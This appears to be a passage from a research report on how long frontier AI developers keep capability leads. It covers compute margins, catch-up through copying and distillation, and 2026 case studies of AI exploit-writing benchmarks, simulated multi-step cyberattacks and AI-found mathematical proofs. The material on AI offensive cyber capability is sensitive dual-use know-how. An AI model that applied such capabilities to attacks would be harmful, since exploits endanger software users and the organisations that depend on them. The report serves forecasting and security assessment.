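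gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden improvement has a simpler explanation than AI-assisted research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute took effect together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have been long enough for a large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

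If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying progress than the rate in either half. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate. This would also be an example of a large σ, since one of the best-funded developers in the world made almost no progress in pretraining for years and then caught up in months.

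Any forecast based on loss depends on how fast loss is assumed to fall. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, its models would cross that range in a month and a half, which is also the lead that a 1.5-fold compute advantage gives. At the average pace, they would take six months. Either way, the forecast is too imprecise to show which of two rivals a month and a half apart would gain a new ability first.

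Loss also puts some models in the wrong order. 机器之心 gives the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

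Neither METR's capability index nor the ECI has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, though this comes from a 5 December note that had less review than its usual reports. As Techkoll summarises it, both indices let models use these tokens flexibly, so models that get better at using them can score higher even if loss hardly changes. The balance between the two sources of progress, longer reasoning and pretraining, has shifted over time at OpenAI. Its models could therefore have improved mainly through longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly through pretraining in 2026, while their overall capability rose steadily.

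Anthropic published its loss figures the day before METR's note. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for the company's best internal model in November. Based on those three points, loss has fallen about twice as fast since April as it did before. METR agrees that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they were measured on different test data.

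### Current compute margins

The clearest public figures show large compute gaps between American and Chinese developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and the gap was even wider for OpenAI. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. That would count as a small margin, but it was only a guess, and it is almost two years old.

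Compute ratios between the leading American developers are harder to establish. Epoch AI's comparison implies that OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, but not how much more. Anthropic still had the higher capability score in late 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. If 14 points correspond to a 24-fold increase in effective compute, this three-point lead corresponds to roughly a doubling. However, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, which may account for some of the difference.

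A lead in total compute can also differ greatly from the lead in a single training run. A smaller developer can put a large share of its chips into one run, and if 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, many developers may be able to train one. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, but also that new methods in 2026 roughly tripled the effective compute of each operation.

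The smaller developer can't put all its compute into one run, though. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A rival with ten times their total compute can test many more ideas, so it may later develop better algorithms even if the two sides' largest runs are the same size.

Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, that lag corresponds to a roughly sixfold difference in effective compute. This is less than the tenfold difference in spending, which fits Epoch AI's view that followers make up only part of a compute deficit. Epoch AI expects the lag to shrink little over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China. The longer-term outlook is less certain, since Chinese companies may smuggle chips, rent them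 abroad or eventually make enough of their own.

### How followers catch up

A follower can try to catch up by inventing better methods. Having little compute may encourage this, because a small developer has more to gain from efficiency and less to lose if a risky run fails. But Epoch AI thinks larger developers probably have the advantage in finding better methods. They can run more experiments, pay researchers more and benefit more from methods that work best at large scale. Google and OpenAI, which both had a lot of compute, developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

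Copying is usually easier than inventing, especially once someone has shown that a result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in seven months with perhaps half the compute. The team had only a general description of the design. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute.

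But a developer that copies a method still has to train a model with it, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that takes, so copying can't do much to shorten a six-week window. It helps most when the follower had missed an important idea and would otherwise have been a year behind. The larger developer can copy too, particularly if the smaller one publishes its models.

Distillation, here meaning training a model on a rival's outputs, favours the follower more clearly. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Distillation can take relatively little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not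 tenfold, and by more than that on narrow ones.

If distillation makes a follower three times as efficient, it more than offsets a 1.5-fold compute deficit. If the deficit is tenfold and σ = ln 2, the larger developer still has a 96% chance of being ahead despite that gain. Distillation also works less well as the follower's model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while its distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 28.9%. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than in general use, and their developers probably still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning to match a rival's reasoning.

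A follower can distil only from a model it can use, so the leader can lengthen the window by not releasing a model. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2. That gap is about three months of progress at the pace METR found for the past year, or twice the lead that a 1.5-fold compute advantage provides. OpenAI's unreleased November model also has a lower loss than any model the company has released. Comparing released models can therefore give the wrong idea of who is ahead, and an ability that appears only in an internal model may go unnoticed outside the company for months.

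Secrecy about methods, such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, has a similar effect, but a single leak could undo much of it. Larsen and colleagues warn that the danger grows if companies agree to limit their models' loss but not their research. Each company would then accumulate unused improvements. A rival could steal them, or a company that broke the agreement could use its own to catch up very quickly.

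A developer can also give up a lead deliberately. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A 1.5-fold compute advantage gives the larger developer an average lead of six weeks, so a delay of that length would cancel it if rivals kept going and nothing else changed.

### When a lead keeps growing

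Most of these routes work only if the follower can keep competing while it catches up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when a temporary lead could become permanent. Sytsma models two competing economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have, and tracks how those gaps change. Some versions of the model also include a gap in capital.

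The gaps affect one another. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, technology spreads to the follower, and it takes time to turn money into working equipment. A stripped-down version with a single gap shows why the balance matters so much. Let x be the logarithm of the leader's advantage, and suppose that it changes at the rate

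dx/dt = (a − b) × x,

where a is the strength of the feedback and b is the strength of the forces that help the follower catch up. Start with a 1.5-fold advantage. If a exceeds b by 0.5 a year, the advantage is about 140-fold after five years. If b exceeds a by the same amount, it shrinks to 1.03-fold. The size of the initial lead affects how long this takes, but not whether the lead grows or shrinks.

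Sytsma ran the full model with thousands of combinations of assumptions because nobody knows how strong each effect really is. In some runs the two economies converged, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Learning from wide use or reinvesting profits was sometimes enough to produce that dominance, even without AI speeding up AI research. The model assumes that advanced AI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably. It therefore applies to a later stage than the present contest between developers, and to countries more than to single companies.

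Sytsma finds that the follower can do much more to change the outcome while the economic gap is small than after it has widened. If the lead comes from wide use of AI and reinvestment, the follower may be able to delay or prevent the leader's dominance, but a lead driven by AI improving itself is generally hard to stop once it has begun.

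## Hacking and mathematics in 2026 as test cases

Twice in 2026, an AI ability arrived so quickly that people called it a leap. In April, an Anthropic model could write working attacks on some of the world's most widely used software, which earlier models could barely do even under easier conditions. In October and November, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved famous conjectures in mathematics. For each episode, we can ask what the leader could do that others couldn't, how large its compute margin was, how far the ability exceeded the trend, and how soon a rival matched it. Both episodes became famous because they looked sudden, so they don't show how often rivals cross a threshold together.

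### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Attackers need to be able to find a flaw and to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both abilities.

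The lead was clearest in writing exploits. The benchmark ExploitBench gives models 41 since-repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and grades how much control each exploit achieves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of them. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did so twice with special tools. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded on 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but academics outside the company led the development of both benchmarks.

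It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations were also looking much harder. The code library curl is a cleaner test, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

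*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes uneven improvement, with continued progress on short challenges but significant progress on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90% chance of getting each step right would complete 3% of its runs, and one with a 96% chance would complete 27%. A modest gain in reliability on each step could therefore have produced the first complete attack.

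### How far it was off trend, and why

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

General capability also jumped, with Mythos Preview scoring about eight points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI than Opus 4.6 had two months before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts this as six months of progress in two. He also cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's own index. A commenter on the article pointed out that these estimates only rescale Anthropic's scores to make them comparable with those of OpenAI's and Google's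 models. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of its jump may have been catching up.

Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are a fluke or catching up, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Training it would then have taken about five times as much compute if Anthropic used the same amount of text, or about 25 times as much if Anthropic increased the text in proportion. Todd doubts that AI-assisted research was the main cause. He cites an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model is on trend for its size, but that being able to increase size again is itself a break with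 the recent past.

The fivefold increase is relative to Anthropic's own earlier models, so it doesn't measure a compute margin over a rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, followed two years of research, so both companies may have made large advances in pretraining at about the same time. Neither company has published the training compute of these models. Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 operations covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models but perhaps not Mythos Preview.

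Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the margin in effective compute. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead about three weeks later, the gap between them is a little over three months of progress. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, that gap equals a factor of about 2.4, which counts as a small margin.

On the hardest task, this small margin accompanied a very large difference in performance. If GPT-5.5 could have reached the top level of ExploitBench on 2 of the 41 flaws, the best that any rival model managed, then going from 2 to 21 with 2.4 times the effective compute implies a transition width, W, of about 3.5. At that width, a 1.5-fold margin could produce a gap of up to 34 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that an important ability can have a narrow transition.

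However, the estimate is fragile because the two intervals overlap and Epoch AI's score includes ExploitBench itself, so a large gain on that test also increases the estimated margin. If the true margin were tenfold, W would be about 29 and the largest gap would be 13 points. The two models also differed most on the top level of ExploitBench, so W is probably larger for a typical task.

### When rivals caught up in hacking

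OpenAI matched part of the result about three weeks later. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level short tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. Three weeks is too short for OpenAI to have trained a model in response, so the two companies reached this level independently.

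These first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI tested a newer version in May, and it completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to measure such differences well. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three more than a third of the time. Still, the newer version's result on the second simulation suggests that further work on a model can get it past a threshold without a new, larger pretraining run.

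OpenAI took longer to catch up on the hardest exploits. No rival had come close by 22 May, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had both nearly completed the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the most capable models averaged 20 of 41 on the top level of ExploitBench. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among those models, OpenAI probably reached the top level between six weeks and three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement.

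Google's date is harder to establish. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. But Gemini 3 Pro was already almost five months old in April. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, and one of them may have been Google's.

Chinese developers took longer. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't predict whether downloadable models would repeat April's jumps.

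Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did so only in part. It completed the 32-step attack once in ten runs. Its overall score on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, was 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. But it never reached the benchmark's top level, where the leaders scored about half. The top-level result matters more to someone who needs a complete exploit.

Z.ai came closer with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. It held back the downloadable version for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, although Z.ai had not changed the underlying base model. A follower therefore closed much of the gap in two months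 without a new pretraining run.

| Rival result | Time after the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 completes the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs | 3 weeks |
| Leading American models average 20 of 41 on the top level of ExploitBench | at most 3.5 months |
| Kimi K3, on its release, can complete the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs | just over 3 months |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | just over 4 months |

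In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and an outside test supports a more cautious conclusion. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models. Even so, GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that such models would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 appeared after about three.

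Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking was therefore short on most tests and somewhat longer on the hardest one. Z.ai's lag of just over four months is what a threefold margin would produce at 24-fold annual growth, although Chinese developers have spent much less than a third as much on compute as their American rivals. Even a lead this short can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared.

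### The mathematics results of October and November

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

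On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

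Earlier systems had achieved much less. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tested Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several. By July 2026, Mythos Preview could do original research with one human partner. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the two found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model usage.

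Nobody has kept a long-running score for solving open problems, so nobody can say how many months ahead of trend the October results were. But mathematicians had noticed a change before then. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), and almost all of them answered before 6 October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. That fits a steep rise in AI capability over the summer better than a single jump in October.

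### Ability or effort?

A developer can get more results by building a better model or by trying more problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model made progress on about 9% of them. A much weaker model with a 1% success rate would still have produced about 40 results. But the number of attempts can't explain the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, since experts had worked on that problem for years. The October results therefore combined a real jump in ability with a very broad search. Giving an older model the same 4,000 problems would show how much each contributed.

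The success rate also helps estimate what a close rival could have done. Suppose the chance of progress on these problems follows the same S-curve as before, and a follower has two thirds of OpenAI's effective compute. The follower would make progress on about 260 problems if W is 100, 220 if W is 24, and 80 if W is 3. Unless the transition is very narrow, both sides would have hundreds of results, and the follower would miss only the leader's most difficult ones.

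The Riemann hypothesis took more effort on a single problem. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The length of the first proof suggests a very large amount of computing, although the argument did not need to be that long. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a 76,000-line version, posted five days later, that is less than a two-hundredth the length of the first. This result also reflects ability and effort, as well as an expert's guidance, so a rival with an equally good model but no such expert might not have found the proof.

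### How long the lead in mathematics lasted

Anthropic's proof came 45 days after OpenAI's release, about the lead that a 1.5-fold compute margin gives at 24-fold annual growth. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two companies solved different problems, one with single prompts and the other with an expert's help, and either may have had the ability for some time before publishing. The short gap does suggest that OpenAI wasn't alone at this level for long, if it was ever alone. It is not known whether OpenAI had more compute for this work, because neither company has published how much it used to train the models or to run them on these problems.

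It isn't publicly clear whether Google or a Chinese developer could have matched either result by early December. The question will also become harder to settle, especially for mathematics. A published proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be in later models' training text, so a rival can demonstrate the same ability only on problems that are still open and about as hard. A hacking benchmark can keep its solutions private, which lets later models take the same test.

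Once OpenAI or Anthropic posts a proof, everyone can use the theorem, so the company keeps an advantage only in finding the next one. A follower can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts, because automatically rejecting the failures takes little compute. In the example with W = 24, the follower would need about 1.7 times as many attempts to get the same number of results. According to the Xena Project's post on the release, about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer could check, so this approach would not yet work for all of them. An exploit, by contrast, is most valuable to an attacker while nobody else knows about it, so a few weeks' lead in hacking can do more harm than the same lead in mathematics.
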